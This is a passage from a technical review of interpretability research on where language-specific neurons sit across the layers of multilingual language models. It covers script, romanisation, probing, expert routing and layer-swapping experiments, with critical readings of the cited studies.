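However, the counts show little of this effect beyond the second layer. Layers 3 to 8 of LLaMA-2 7B, where the model assembles longer words, have very few LAPE neurons. The neurons that assemble words may fire too rarely to pass the filter, or they may work on many languages. This would also explain why Salim and colleagues improved the model's understanding of Javanese and Sundanese by training early layers that have almost no language-specific neurons.

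BLOOM 7B provides even clearer evidence that word assembly doesn't need neurons that LAPE would count. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, including this one, but Tang and colleagues found no language-specific neurons in its first four layers. The main gap in this evidence is that the detailed experiments used English words. Kaplan and colleagues did test Arabic by adding vocabulary entries to LLaMA-2 7B, which they built from the model's internal vectors for split words. The model predicted the new Arabic tokens with 40% accuracy, compared with 12% when the entries started from the average of the fragments' embeddings. The model therefore assembles Arabic words too, but this test doesn't show at which layer.

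### Changing the script but not the language

Romanisation rewrites a text in the Latin alphabet, changing its script but not its language. Hindi "पानी" (water) becomes "pānī" or, without diacritics, "pani". *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) used an automatic transliterator to romanise about 1,000 sentences in each of nine languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. It compared the neurons LAPE selected for the native text with those LAPE selected for the romanised text, and did the same for features from sparse autoencoders.

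Their measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the language-specific neurons for native and romanised text in the same language was usually below 0.3 and averaged about 0.11. Even romanised text with and without diacritics shared relatively few neurons. The neurons for romanised text had almost no overlap with those for English, so the model does not just treat romanised Hindi as English. The neuron overlap between native and romanised text peaked at about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16, while the overlap for sparse features stayed low in every layer.

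Verma and colleagues describe the two sets as nearly disjoint, which is fair for a Jaccard similarity of 0.11 but less so for 0.3. Two lists of 100 neurons each have a similarity of 0.11 if they share about 20 neurons, and 0.30 (46/154) if they share 46. Two random lists, each containing 1% of the model's neurons, would have a similarity of only about 0.005. Some neurons therefore respond to the same language in both scripts, especially in the middle layers.

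#### Is it only the tokenizer?

One objection is that romanisation changes all the tokens, so the selected neurons would have to change too. Verma and colleagues reply that the separation can't be merely a tokenizer effect, because the overlap stays low well past the input. This does show that the model never fully merges the two versions, but the separation could still come from the tokens. Differences between token embeddings can persist through many layers, and in the last layers the model has to predict Devanagari tokens for one version and Latin tokens for the other. Most LAPE neurons in the Llama 3 models are in the later layers and will dominate the overall overlap, so the low total is weak evidence about the first layers.

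Another problem is that the comparison group changed along with the script. Verma and colleagues ran LAPE on all the native texts together and then on all the romanised texts together, so romanised Hindi was compared with languages that were all written in Latin letters. The group affects which neurons LAPE selects, because romanisation leaves English text essentially unchanged, yet LAPE still selects some English neurons only in the native condition. Romanising one language at a time would avoid this problem.

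#### Larger models and romanised translation

The separation might also arise because the models can't understand romanised text. To check this, Verma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and tested how well these models translate both versions into English. The average overlap rose to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, still far from complete, and the overlap with English stayed near zero in both models. The table gives some of the models' translation scores, which measure how similar a translation is to a reference translation.

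| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models understand romanised text and still process it separately. This is convincing for Russian, where romanisation lowers the models' scores very little. For Japanese, they lose most of their score, so the low overlap may partly reflect a failure to understand the text. Romanised Chinese is also ambiguous, because many characters have the same Latin spelling.

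### Shuffling, typology and interventions

Unlike romanisation, shuffling the words in each sentence keeps the script but destroys most of the syntax. When Verma and colleagues ran LAPE on shuffled text, it mostly selected the same neurons as on the original text. The overlap was around 0.6, and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Sparse features changed somewhat more for several Latin-script languages in Llama-3.2-1B. Overall, language-specific neurons seem to depend much more on which words and characters appear than on their order.

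The overlap in neurons between languages fits this explanation. *Language Arithmetics* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 language-specific neurons, about three-quarters of each language's total. Languages in non-Latin scripts share very few with Latin-script languages. But Swedish and Danish also have similar grammar, so this comparison can't separate the effect of shared tokens from the effect of being closely related.

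Verma and colleagues also tested whether the neurons' average activations in a language could predict its family, syntax and sound system, as recorded in a typological database. Neurons that LAPE selected in both scripts predicted these properties better than those it selected in only one. Language family was predictable in early layers, while sound systems became predictable mainly in the deepest ones. Related languages often share word fragments, so a model could encode the family early on without representing any grammar.

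#### What the neurons do

Verma and colleagues tested the neurons' effects by replacing their activations on Hindi text with their averages from English text, and vice versa. They measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The table shows the perplexity after the replacement divided by the original perplexity.

| Model | Text | Neurons selected in both scripts | Neurons selected only in native script |
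|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | English | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |

The native-only neurons clearly matter, but their effect changes direction between the two Llama models. Replacing them makes English harder to predict and Hindi apparently easier in the smaller model, but English easier and Hindi harder in the larger one. Verma and colleagues attribute the smaller model's low Hindi perplexity to its switching to English, which it predicts more easily. That only makes sense if they measured perplexity on the model's own continuations, since switching to English should make a fixed Hindi text harder to predict. They suggest that switches to other languages, such as Bengali, explain the large increase in Hindi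 perplexity in Llama-3-8B.

They also set neurons to zero, grouping them by whether LAPE still selected them after shuffling. Removing the Hindi neurons that were still selected multiplied perplexity by 2.8 in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.3 in Llama-3-8B, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Without these Hindi neurons, the models sometimes mixed Devanagari and Latin letters within a word, which suggests that the neurons help keep the output in one script. For English in Llama-3-8B, though, the removal slightly lowered perplexity. The random controls were also unreliable in Gemma-2-2B, where removing random neurons cut English perplexity by more than two-thirds and tripled Chinese perplexity.

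The paper concludes that neurons matter most when they are stable under changes to the script or word order. The shuffling results partly support this, but the romanisation results mostly contradict it, since the native-only neurons usually had larger effects than the shared ones. A more cautious reading is that many important neurons are specific to a script and largely unaffected by word order. The interventions covered all layers at once, so they can't show what the early neurons do.

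### A U-shape without multilingual training

In the Persian encoder ParsBERT, language-specific neurons cluster near both ends even though the model was trained only on Persian text. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* found a similar pattern in units specific to grammatical case and gender. These units are entries in each layer's output vector, not feed-forward neurons. The number of case units is low in layer 1, rises sharply in layer 2, drops in the middle layers and is highest in layer 12, the last. The number of gender units also peaks in layers 2 and 12.

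This test doesn't separate case and gender from language and script, though. Most of the case-specific units respond to the instrumental case, which Russian marks with regular noun endings but English, French and German do not. Such a unit might just respond to Cyrillic text. Repeating the analysis within Russian would remove this problem.

### Does vocabulary size explain the early peak?

A tokenizer with a small vocabulary cuts text into shorter pieces, which could produce more early LAPE neurons. Each piece occurs more often, so its detector is more likely to pass the activity filter, and the model has to assemble more words from pieces. This might explain why LLaMA-2 has a large early cluster and most other models don't.

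The table compares rounded vocabulary sizes with the LAPE results given earlier. None of the papers discussed here makes this comparison. The percentages in brackets are again what an even spread over all layers would give.

| Model | Vocabulary | LAPE neurons in the first five layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32,000 | 27% (16%) |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32,000 | 28% (13%) |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 32,000 | 24% (6%) |
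| SmolLM3-3B | 128,000 | 12% (14%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 4% (16%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 131,000 | Few |
| BLOOM 7B | 251,000 | Under 0.1% (17%) |
| Aya Expanse 8B and 32B | 256,000 | Few |

The pattern is in the expected direction. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, with vocabularies of about 152,000 and 262,000 tokens, also fit it, since Namazifard and Galke found their language-specific neurons concentrated in the upper layers. But the three models with a small vocabulary all belong to the LLaMA-2 family, so they are closer to one data point than three. LLaMA-2 also differs from the other models in that its training data contained very little text in languages other than English, and it is older than every other model in the table except BLOOM.

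Vocabulary size is not the only factor. SmolLM3 and Llama 3.1 have vocabularies of the same size, yet SmolLM3 has three times the share of LAPE neurons in its first five layers. Kojima and colleagues found an early peak in XGLM, which also has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and for several languages in the smaller BLOOM models, which have the same vocabulary as BLOOM 7B. The XGLM and BLOOM results are weaker evidence because they come from average precision, which has no activity filter, and their counts include attention units. Vocabulary size may therefore have more effect on which early neurons LAPE can find than on whether such neurons exist.

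### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The cleanest test of vocabulary's effect would be to train otherwise identical models on the same text with different tokenizers. In a byte-level model, the vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes. Every Thai character takes three bytes in UTF-8, and the first two are always one of two pairs. A neuron that detected these pairs would fire on about a third of Thai bytes, far more often than a detector for a typical Thai token in a large vocabulary. If small vocabularies cause the early peak, it should be pronounced in a byte-level model. French and Spanish would share nearly all their bytes, so an early neuron that distinguished them would have to use longer byte sequences.

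If each language had its own vocabulary, the French "de" and the Spanish "de" would be different tokens, and every token would belong to only one language. If early neurons mainly detect tokens, such a model should have many more early neurons specific to French or Spanish than a model with a shared vocabulary.

Cloning a language would separate the effects of tokens from those of grammar. One could copy an English corpus and give every token in the copy a new number, so that "dog" is token 500 in one version and token 32,500 in the other. The two versions would have identical grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. Early neurons specific to one version could not reflect a difference in grammar. They could still help convert tokens into concepts, because the model would benefit from mapping both "dog" tokens to the same concept.

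A simpler test needs no new training. One could give a model each vocabulary token on its own and record whether a neuron fires. Let s(t) be 1 if it fires on token t and 0 if it doesn't, and let fₖ(t) be the share of tokens in language k that are t. If the neuron depends only on the current token, its firing rate in that language should be

pₖ = Σₜ fₖ(t) s(t)

This must hold almost exactly for the first layer of a model like Pythia. In LLaMA-2, a close match between the predicted and measured rates would show that the early cluster is essentially a set of token detectors. A neuron that fired on "de" in French sentences but not in Spanish ones would have to be using the surrounding text.

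## The middle layers: few selective neurons, but language still readable

Researchers often call the middle layers "language-agnostic", which can mean three different things:

- few neurons in these layers fire mainly for one language
- a sentence and its translation have similar vectors there
- the vectors contain no information about the language of the text

The LAPE counts support the claim about neurons for most models, and the similarity curves support the claim about translations. Both results are compatible with the middle layers retaining language information. Classifiers can still identify the language from middle-layer vectors, very accurately when given the average vector of a whole sentence.

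### How language can survive without selective neurons

Suppose the residual vector has only three coordinates, two for meaning and one for language. The language coordinate is 1 for French and −1 for Chinese. A French sentence and its Chinese translation might then have the vectors

French: (9, 3, 1)

Chinese: (9, 3, −1)

Their cosine similarity is 89/91, or 0.98. An unrelated French sentence with the vector (3, −9, 1) has a similarity of 0.01 to the first sentence. The similarities therefore depend mostly on meaning, but a linear classifier, or probe, can identify the language every time from the third coordinate.

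Suppose a neuron has gate weights g = (1, 0, 1). The product x·g is 10 for the French sentence and 8 for the Chinese one. Both are above zero, so LAPE counts the neuron as firing on both sentences. The language slightly changes how strongly the neuron fires, but not whether it fires.

If the layer then adds (2, 5, 0) to both vectors, they become (11, 8, 1) and (11, 8, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.99 even though the layer has removed nothing. To erase the language, the layer would have to treat the two languages differently, adding −1 to the third coordinate for French and +1 for Chinese. Erasing it would also have little benefit, since the model usually needs that information again to choose the next word.

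Real models are more complicated than this example, because information about language can be spread over many directions and interact with meaning. But the example shows that a layer can have few language-selective neurons and represent translations similarly, while the language can still be read perfectly from its activations.

### Sentences and language centroids

Martins and Dunn tested whether sentences in Llama 3.2 1B group by language or by content. They used 400,000 sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At every layer, they averaged the token vectors in each sentence, then averaged those sentence vectors within each language to get its centroid. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to just under 100% of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid.

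The weakest results were in the early layers, not the middle of the network. On Europarl, the lowest figure was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. When Martins and Dunn repeated the test on TED talks, the lowest was 92%, for French in layer 3, and every figure from layer 9 onwards was above 97%.

They conclude that language is "the major factor organizing the embedding space", but the test can't show this. Let a sentence's vector be m + l, where m is its meaning and l its language. The sentences are translations of each other, so the average meaning m̄ is the same in all three languages, and the centroid of a language is m̄ plus its language vector. If meaning and language lie at right angles, the squared distances from a French sentence are

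to the French centroid: ‖m − m̄‖²

to the Spanish centroid: ‖m − m̄‖² + ‖l(French) − l(Spanish)‖²

The French centroid is closer no matter how small the language difference is. (Martins and Dunn use cosine distance on standardised vectors, but essentially the same argument applies.) A score of 99% therefore shows that the language information is consistently present, not that it outweighs the meaning. Translations can still have very similar vectors.

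The classifier for about 200 languages never scored below 0.88, but *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes that methods of this kind may confuse language with script, tokenization or subject matter. Script clearly helps in some cases. Thai, the only language in the dataset written in Thai script, scores at least 0.99 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares Devanagari with several other languages, scores 0.74 to 0.77. But Spanish and Portuguese score at least 0.93 in every layer despite sharing a script. Spanish rises from 0.93 in layer 1 to 0.97 in most of the middle layers, so it becomes slightly easier to identify there.

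### Language from context

Another experiment by Martins and Dunn suggests that the language information in the middle layers comes from context, not only from the token embeddings. They collected about 70 sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each one and averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence.

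The ambiguous sentence moved towards the centroid of the preceding sentence's language even though its own tokens had not changed, so attention must have brought in information from that preceding sentence. The movement was largest for French, where it was much smaller in the first and last layers than in the layers between them. Martins and Dunn suggest that the vectors in the first and last layers already identify the language more firmly. The movement in layer 1 may also be small because attention has had only one chance to bring in the context.

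They also report that the model leans towards Spanish when the sentence has no context. The share of ambiguous sentences closest to each centroid varies a lot between layers, though:

| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 12 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

None of these sentences could be French, so the result for layer 15 must reflect something other than language. The centroids come from parliamentary speeches and the test sentences from news, so differences in length or style may affect the result. Some sentences are also not fully ambiguous between Spanish and Portuguese. Two of the seven published examples contain "continua" and "humanitária", which are spelled "continúa" and "humanitaria" in Spanish. These spellings could explain part of the early preference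 for Portuguese.

As further evidence of a Spanish lean, Martins and Dunn point out that Portuguese context moves the sentences more than Spanish context does. This comparison is unreliable too, because in the published examples the Portuguese context sentence is longer than the Spanish one and has a different meaning. The broader finding that context changes the language part of the vector doesn't depend on this comparison.

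All these tests use one small model and average over whole sentences. They also don't measure neurons, so they can't show how many selective neurons the same layers contain.

### Single tokens give a weaker signal

Language is harder to read from one token. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained probes to identify a sentence's language from the vector of one randomly chosen token. In the 24-layer BLOOM-560M, accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. The dip was deeper in XLM-R, a 12-layer multilingual encoder, where accuracy was 78% in layer 1, between 49% and 54% in layers 4 to 9, and 89% in layer 12. Even the lowest figures are far above chance, because there were dozens of possible languages.

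Averaging probably explains much of the difference from Martins and Dunn's results. All the tokens in a French sentence can share a French component, while the components for their individual meanings vary. Averaging 25 tokens keeps the shared component and shrinks the varying ones by a factor of five, if they vary independently. The BLOOM probes were also trained on only 80 sentences per language, compared with about 4,000 for Llama 3.2 1B.

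The dip is still informative because it developed during training. After 1,000 training steps, BLOOM-560M's probes were accurate in every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen in the early and middle layers but not in the last layers. So the middle layers seem to become less language-specific, but only as a matter of degree.

### Are the early layers neutral instead?

*CLaS-Bench* concludes that early layers encode language-agnostic features and later layers encode language-specific ones, which is almost the reverse of the usual account. Its probes for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B are over 99% accurate from layer 14 of 32 onwards, and the average vectors of different languages become steadily less similar with depth.

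The encode, process and decode explanation places the language-neutral stage in the middle layers, whereas *CLaS-Bench* places it at the beginning. The paper's probes identify the language almost perfectly in layers that should be neutral on the usual account. Its placement of the neutral stage also conflicts with Martins and Dunn's results, in which the classifier did best in layer 1.

The measurements may be compatible. If the probes saw single tokens, an early vector would often come from a token that several languages share, such as a number or "de". Later vectors also contain context, which makes the language easier to identify. Low accuracy in the early layers would then mean that the vectors contain too little context, rather than that the model has moved to a neutral representation. The task is also easier than choosing between 200 languages, because each probe only separates one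 language from a mixture of others, and guessing would be right half the time.

An intervention in the same study gives another reason to doubt that the early layers are neutral. Adding the difference between two languages' average vectors to an early layer changed the output language, even at low strength. The early layers therefore have a usable language direction, although the added vector could stay in the residual stream until later layers use it.

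### Neurons that respond to shared concepts

Some of the middle neurons that aren't specific to a language might respond to the same concept in every language. Riemenschneider and Frank tested this with 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". They collected English sentences with and without each concept and machine-translated them into the other languages. They scored each feed-forward neuron by average precision, as Kojima and colleagues did for languages, and listed the top 500 neurons for every concept in every language.

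Two languages shared, on average, about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for the same concept. BLOOM-560M has roughly 98,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists would share about 0.5%. When Riemenschneider and Frank compared the lists layer by layer, the overlap was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The first layers also had many neurons that predicted a concept, but languages shared fewer of them. Those neurons may respond to particular words or word fragments. BLOOM 7B showed the same trends.

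To test what the neurons do, they also took the top 500 "earthquake" neurons from the Spanish sentences, set them to the values typical of text about earthquakes, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, but after 400,000 steps it did so mostly in English. Apparently, these neurons encoded both the concept and the language early in training, and mainly the concept later. This is good evidence for shared neurons, although five-sixths of each list still differed between languages.

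*Sharing Matters* measured how much BLOOMZ-7B depends on neurons that are active in all ten tested languages. For each test question, the paper classified the model's neurons by the languages in which they were active at the last token, then switched off one group at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Neurons switched off | Share of neurons | English | German |
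|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% |
| Active in all ten languages | 10% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Active in some languages | 10% | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| Active in one language | 3% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| Random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% |

The shared neurons are clearly important, but perhaps not because they represent meaning. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score of 3.5% suggests that the model often stopped giving a valid answer. The shared neurons also make much larger contributions to the output on average, so switching them off removes more than switching off the same number of random neurons. A fairer control would switch off neurons with equally strong activations.

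The shared neurons' average contributions were largest in the upper layers, so this experiment doesn't locate them in the middle layers either. Almost no neuron stayed in the same group for every question, so "shared" here describes how a neuron responds to one question and its translations, not a fixed property of the neuron.

### Which experts each language uses

Mixture-of-experts models also show how languages share parts of a layer, but the parts are experts (whole feed-forward blocks) rather than neurons. The router scores the experts by multiplying the residual vector by a weight matrix, so its scores can depend on the language, like a linear probe's output, but they don't have to. In the three-coordinate example, a router with no weight on the third coordinate would send French and Chinese to the same experts, even though the language would still be perfectly readable from the vector.

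*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang et al., 2025) compared the routing of English sentences with that of their translations into 12 languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, the routing differed most in the first and last layers for every language. The differences also formed a U shape across the layers of GPT-OSS-20B, but they were larger at the start than at the end. The pattern was less regular in the other two models. Phi-3.5-MoE sent all languages to the same few experts in its first layer, and OLMoE, which was built for English, had a clear U shape only for languages it could partly understand, such as French and Chinese.

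Bandarkar and colleagues also compared routing for general English text with routing for English text about mathematics and medicine. These differences were weaker than those between languages, and they were largest in the middle layers. This comparison is close to the topic control that the neuron counts lack. At least for routing, not every broad property of a text produces the U shape.

Routing in the middle layers still varied somewhat with language. Closely related languages such as Bengali and Assamese had much more similar routing than distant ones such as Bengali and French. Bandarkar and colleagues also improved the models' mathematics in other languages by favouring the middle-layer experts that the models use for mathematics in English. In Qwen3, this raised average accuracy outside English from 76.4% to 78.0%. Similar changes in other layers reduced performance.

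#### Switching off language-exclusive experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that receive tokens mostly from one language. These experts were common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and more common again towards the end. Chen and colleagues then blocked each language's own experts in one part of the network at a time and tested the model on school mathematics problems. The last column averages their results for German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Chinese and English.

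| Layers with blocked experts | Bengali | Swahili | Other six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.8% | 89.4% |
| Early | 53.6% | 6.8% | 87.4% |
| Middle | 84.0% | 48.0% | 89.5% |
| Late | 72.4% | 20.4% | 89.1% |

Bengali and Swahili account for most of the drop in accuracy. For the other languages, blocking the early experts lowers accuracy by two points on average, and blocking the late ones barely lowers it. However, blocking the late experts reduces the share of answers in the correct language from 91% to 57% across all eight languages.

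Blocking exclusive experts in the middle layers has a small effect partly because there are fewer of them to block. Chen and colleagues would need to block equal numbers in each part of the network to compare the importance of individual experts. Even so, the losses for Bengali and Swahili from blocking early experts are good evidence that some language-specific units near the input matter for understanding.

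Since a neuron fires only when its expert is used, this routing could by itself produce a U-shaped LAPE curve in these models.

### Swapping layers between two models

If the middle layers can work on any language, middle layers trained on English mathematics should also help with mathematics in Telugu. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some on English mathematics problems and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the first few layers of a mathematics copy, and up to two of its last layers, with those of a copy trained on one of the other four languages. In some versions, they averaged the two copies' weights in the layers next to the swapped ones.

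The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems in each language. Scores for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs, and scores for the swapped models are averages over nine pairs with the default settings.

| Language | Original model | Language model | Mathematics model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
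| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

The swap beats both fine-tuned models for Swahili and Telugu but not for Bengali or Japanese. With the best settings, Bengali reaches 38.7%, barely above the mathematics model, while Japanese is still lower. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that their Japanese models were weak, because fine-tuning had hardly improved them on other tests.

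The gains for Swahili and Telugu show that middle layers tuned on English can work with input layers tuned on another language. They don't show that the middle vectors lack language information, because the mathematics layers could leave it in place. The fine-tuning was also short, so the two models' vectors had probably not diverged much. Since the recommended settings all take the language layers from the ends, the scores don't show how much worse a swap in the middle would be.

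The swap worked even without replacing any of the last layers outright. This makes sense because the test checks only the final number, so the model mainly has to understand the question and can reason in any language.

Where the weights changed during fine-tuning may be more relevant to the neuron counts. In the language models, the largest changes were in the attention blocks of the first and last few layers. The feed-forward weights changed noticeably only in the last few layers. Near the input, Llama 3.1 can apparently adapt to a language mainly through attention, which fits with it having almost no language-specific neurons there.

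## The last layers: choosing the next token in the right language

Language-specific neurons may cluster near the output because most tokens in the vocabulary are common in only one language or a few. The last layers have to raise the scores of plausible next tokens, so a neuron that raises the scores of a group of related tokens will often be useful in only one language. This fits most of what researchers know about late neurons. However, nearly all the neuron counts come from passages written in a single language, so they can't distinguish neurons that respond to the text so far from neurons that help to produce the next token.

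### From one neuron to the token scores

With W for the unembedding matrix and r_L for the residual vector after the last layer, the model's final scores are

scores = W Norm(r_L)

In the Llama models, Norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, ρ. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which we can treat as part of W.) Each neuron j contributes aⱼdⱼ, its activation times its output vector, to the residual vector and so adds

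(aⱼ / ρ) W dⱼ

to the scores. This is the neuron's direct effect. The list W dⱼ has one number for each token in the vocabulary and doesn't depend on the text, so researchers can calculate it from the weights alone. The text only determines how large aⱼ is and whether it is positive or negative.

The direct effect leaves out anything that later layers do in response to the neuron, so it is a good summary for the last few layers and a poor one for the first few. It also treats ρ as fixed, although a neuron with a long output vector can change it. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 medium, with an output vector almost at right angles to the unembedding rows, so it hardly changed the order of the tokens. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation shrank all the other contributions and the probabilities became more even. A neuron like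 this can make a prediction less certain but can't change it from English to Chinese.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "flower", "tree", "花" (flower) and "树" (tree), and the residual vector has two coordinates. The first is positive for flowers and negative for trees, and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. Before the last feed-forward block, the vector is (1, −0.5), which represents a flower with a slight lean towards English. This example ignores normalisation.

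Two neurons could now fire, each with an activation of 3. The language neuron's output vector is (0, 0.5), and the concept neuron's is (0.5, 0). The table shows each token's score, with its probability in brackets.

| Token | Unembedding row | Neither fires | Language neuron fires | Concept neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, −1) | 2.5 (72%) | 1.0 (12%) | 5.5 (73%) |
| tree | (−2, −1) | −1.5 (1%) | −3.0 (0%) | −4.5 (0%) |
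| 花 | (2, 1) | 1.5 (26%) | 3.0 (86%) | 4.5 (27%) |
| 树 | (−2, 1) | −2.5 (0%) | −1.0 (2%) | −5.5 (0%) |

The language neuron raises both Chinese tokens by 1.5 and lowers both English tokens by 1.5, so "花" overtakes "flower". The concept neuron raises both words for flower by 3, which almost rules out the words for tree but leaves "flower" one point ahead of "花".

The concept neuron is useful in both languages, but the language neuron improves the prediction only when the next token should be Chinese. Training should therefore make the language neuron fire mainly on Chinese text, which would give it a low LAPE. If the neuron is gated, it could also have a negative activation, such as −3, on English text and raise the English tokens instead.

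A real vocabulary probably has something like the second coordinate, because Chinese tokens should all score high in Chinese text and low elsewhere, and the simplest way to achieve this is for their unembedding rows to share a component. Real neurons can also be narrower than the one in the example. One might raise the scores of only Chinese measure words, which would make it specific to Chinese even though it wouldn't raise the scores of Chinese tokens in general.

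### Neurons that raise or lower sets of tokens

The idea that feed-forward neurons act on sets of tokens predates the work on language-specific neurons. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split each block's output into the contributions of single neurons and found that these often promote a recognisable concept. They used this finding to reduce GPT-2's toxic output by almost half.

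Gurnee and colleagues later sorted such neurons in GPT-2 medium into three types. A prediction neuron raises a small set of tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged. One raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One in GPT-2 separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. The language neuron in the four-token example is also a partition neuron.

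Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but at the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five of the GPT-2 medium models they studied, each trained from different random weights. Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token actually belongs to the set whose probability they lower. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a correction for overconfident predictions, for example when the next token is likely but not certain to be a year.

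These models learned almost entirely from English text, so late neurons that act on particular sets of tokens can form without multilingual training. In a multilingual model, many of these sets would naturally contain words from only one language.

Most neurons mix several sets of tokens and are less specific than these examples. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured the kurtosis of W dⱼ, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects most others. In LLaMA-2 7B, neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept typically ranked around the 90th percentile for kurtosis. In OLMo 2, an English-focused model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers. To separate the sets of tokens that a neuron mixes, Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method that splits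 its weights into separate directions. They didn't study languages, but their result suggests that a neuron LAPE classifies as Chinese could also raise the logits of unrelated tokens.

### Which tokens do language-specific neurons raise?

The obvious test is to list the tokens whose logits are raised by the neurons LAPE selects in each layer, but no published study seems to have done this systematically. The nearest equivalent, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), projects language-specific features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons, onto the vocabulary. Features from shallow layers raise generic tokens or a mixture of languages, while those from deeper layers increasingly raise coherent words and word forms of one language. This is what the vocabulary account predicts, although the projection is also less reliable in shallow layers.

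A projection can be misleading in deeper layers too. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examined features for informal language in Gemma 2 9B. Some distinguished informal from neutral text only in Hebrew or Russian, but often projected to English tokens. The paper doesn't treat the projected tokens as proof of a feature's language, and suggests that the unembedding is biased towards English. Someone who looked only at the top tokens could therefore mistake a Russian neuron for an English one.

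Arora and colleagues instead measured neurons' effects on real prompts. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed, both directly and through later layers, to the combined score of the top five tokens. They then looked for neurons whose contributions distinguished one language from the other eight.

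Arora and colleagues found hundreds of these neurons throughout the network, with a large peak in the final layers. One neuron in the last layer is labeled "output text in Chinese". Another there contributes 9.4% of the combined score on Arabic prompts and 0.01% on the others. Some neurons contribute negatively, lowering the top tokens' scores. No single neuron controls the output language. The researchers suggest that many of the neurons handle something narrower, such as one part of speech in one language.

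The published lists for individual languages also differ in how many neurons are in the last two layers. Those layers contain 12 of the 20 neurons listed for Arabic, two of the 17 for German, and only one of the 17 English neurons with the largest contributions. This would make sense if the model defaulted to English and needed the most late correction for a language that shares few tokens with English. But there were only six prompts per language, all with nearly the same wording, and one of the English neurons, in the first layer, responds to the word "Answer", which was part of the prompt.

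### Reading one language and writing another

The antonym prompts have the same weakness as almost every count of language-specific neurons, which is that the model reads and continues in the same language. If that language is French, a neuron that detects French text and a neuron that makes French tokens more likely will fire on the same passages, so LAPE can't distinguish them.

The table shows how two idealised neurons would behave on translation prompts, at the position where the model predicts the first word of its answer.

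| Neuron | French text | Chinese text | French into Chinese | Chinese into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises French input | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
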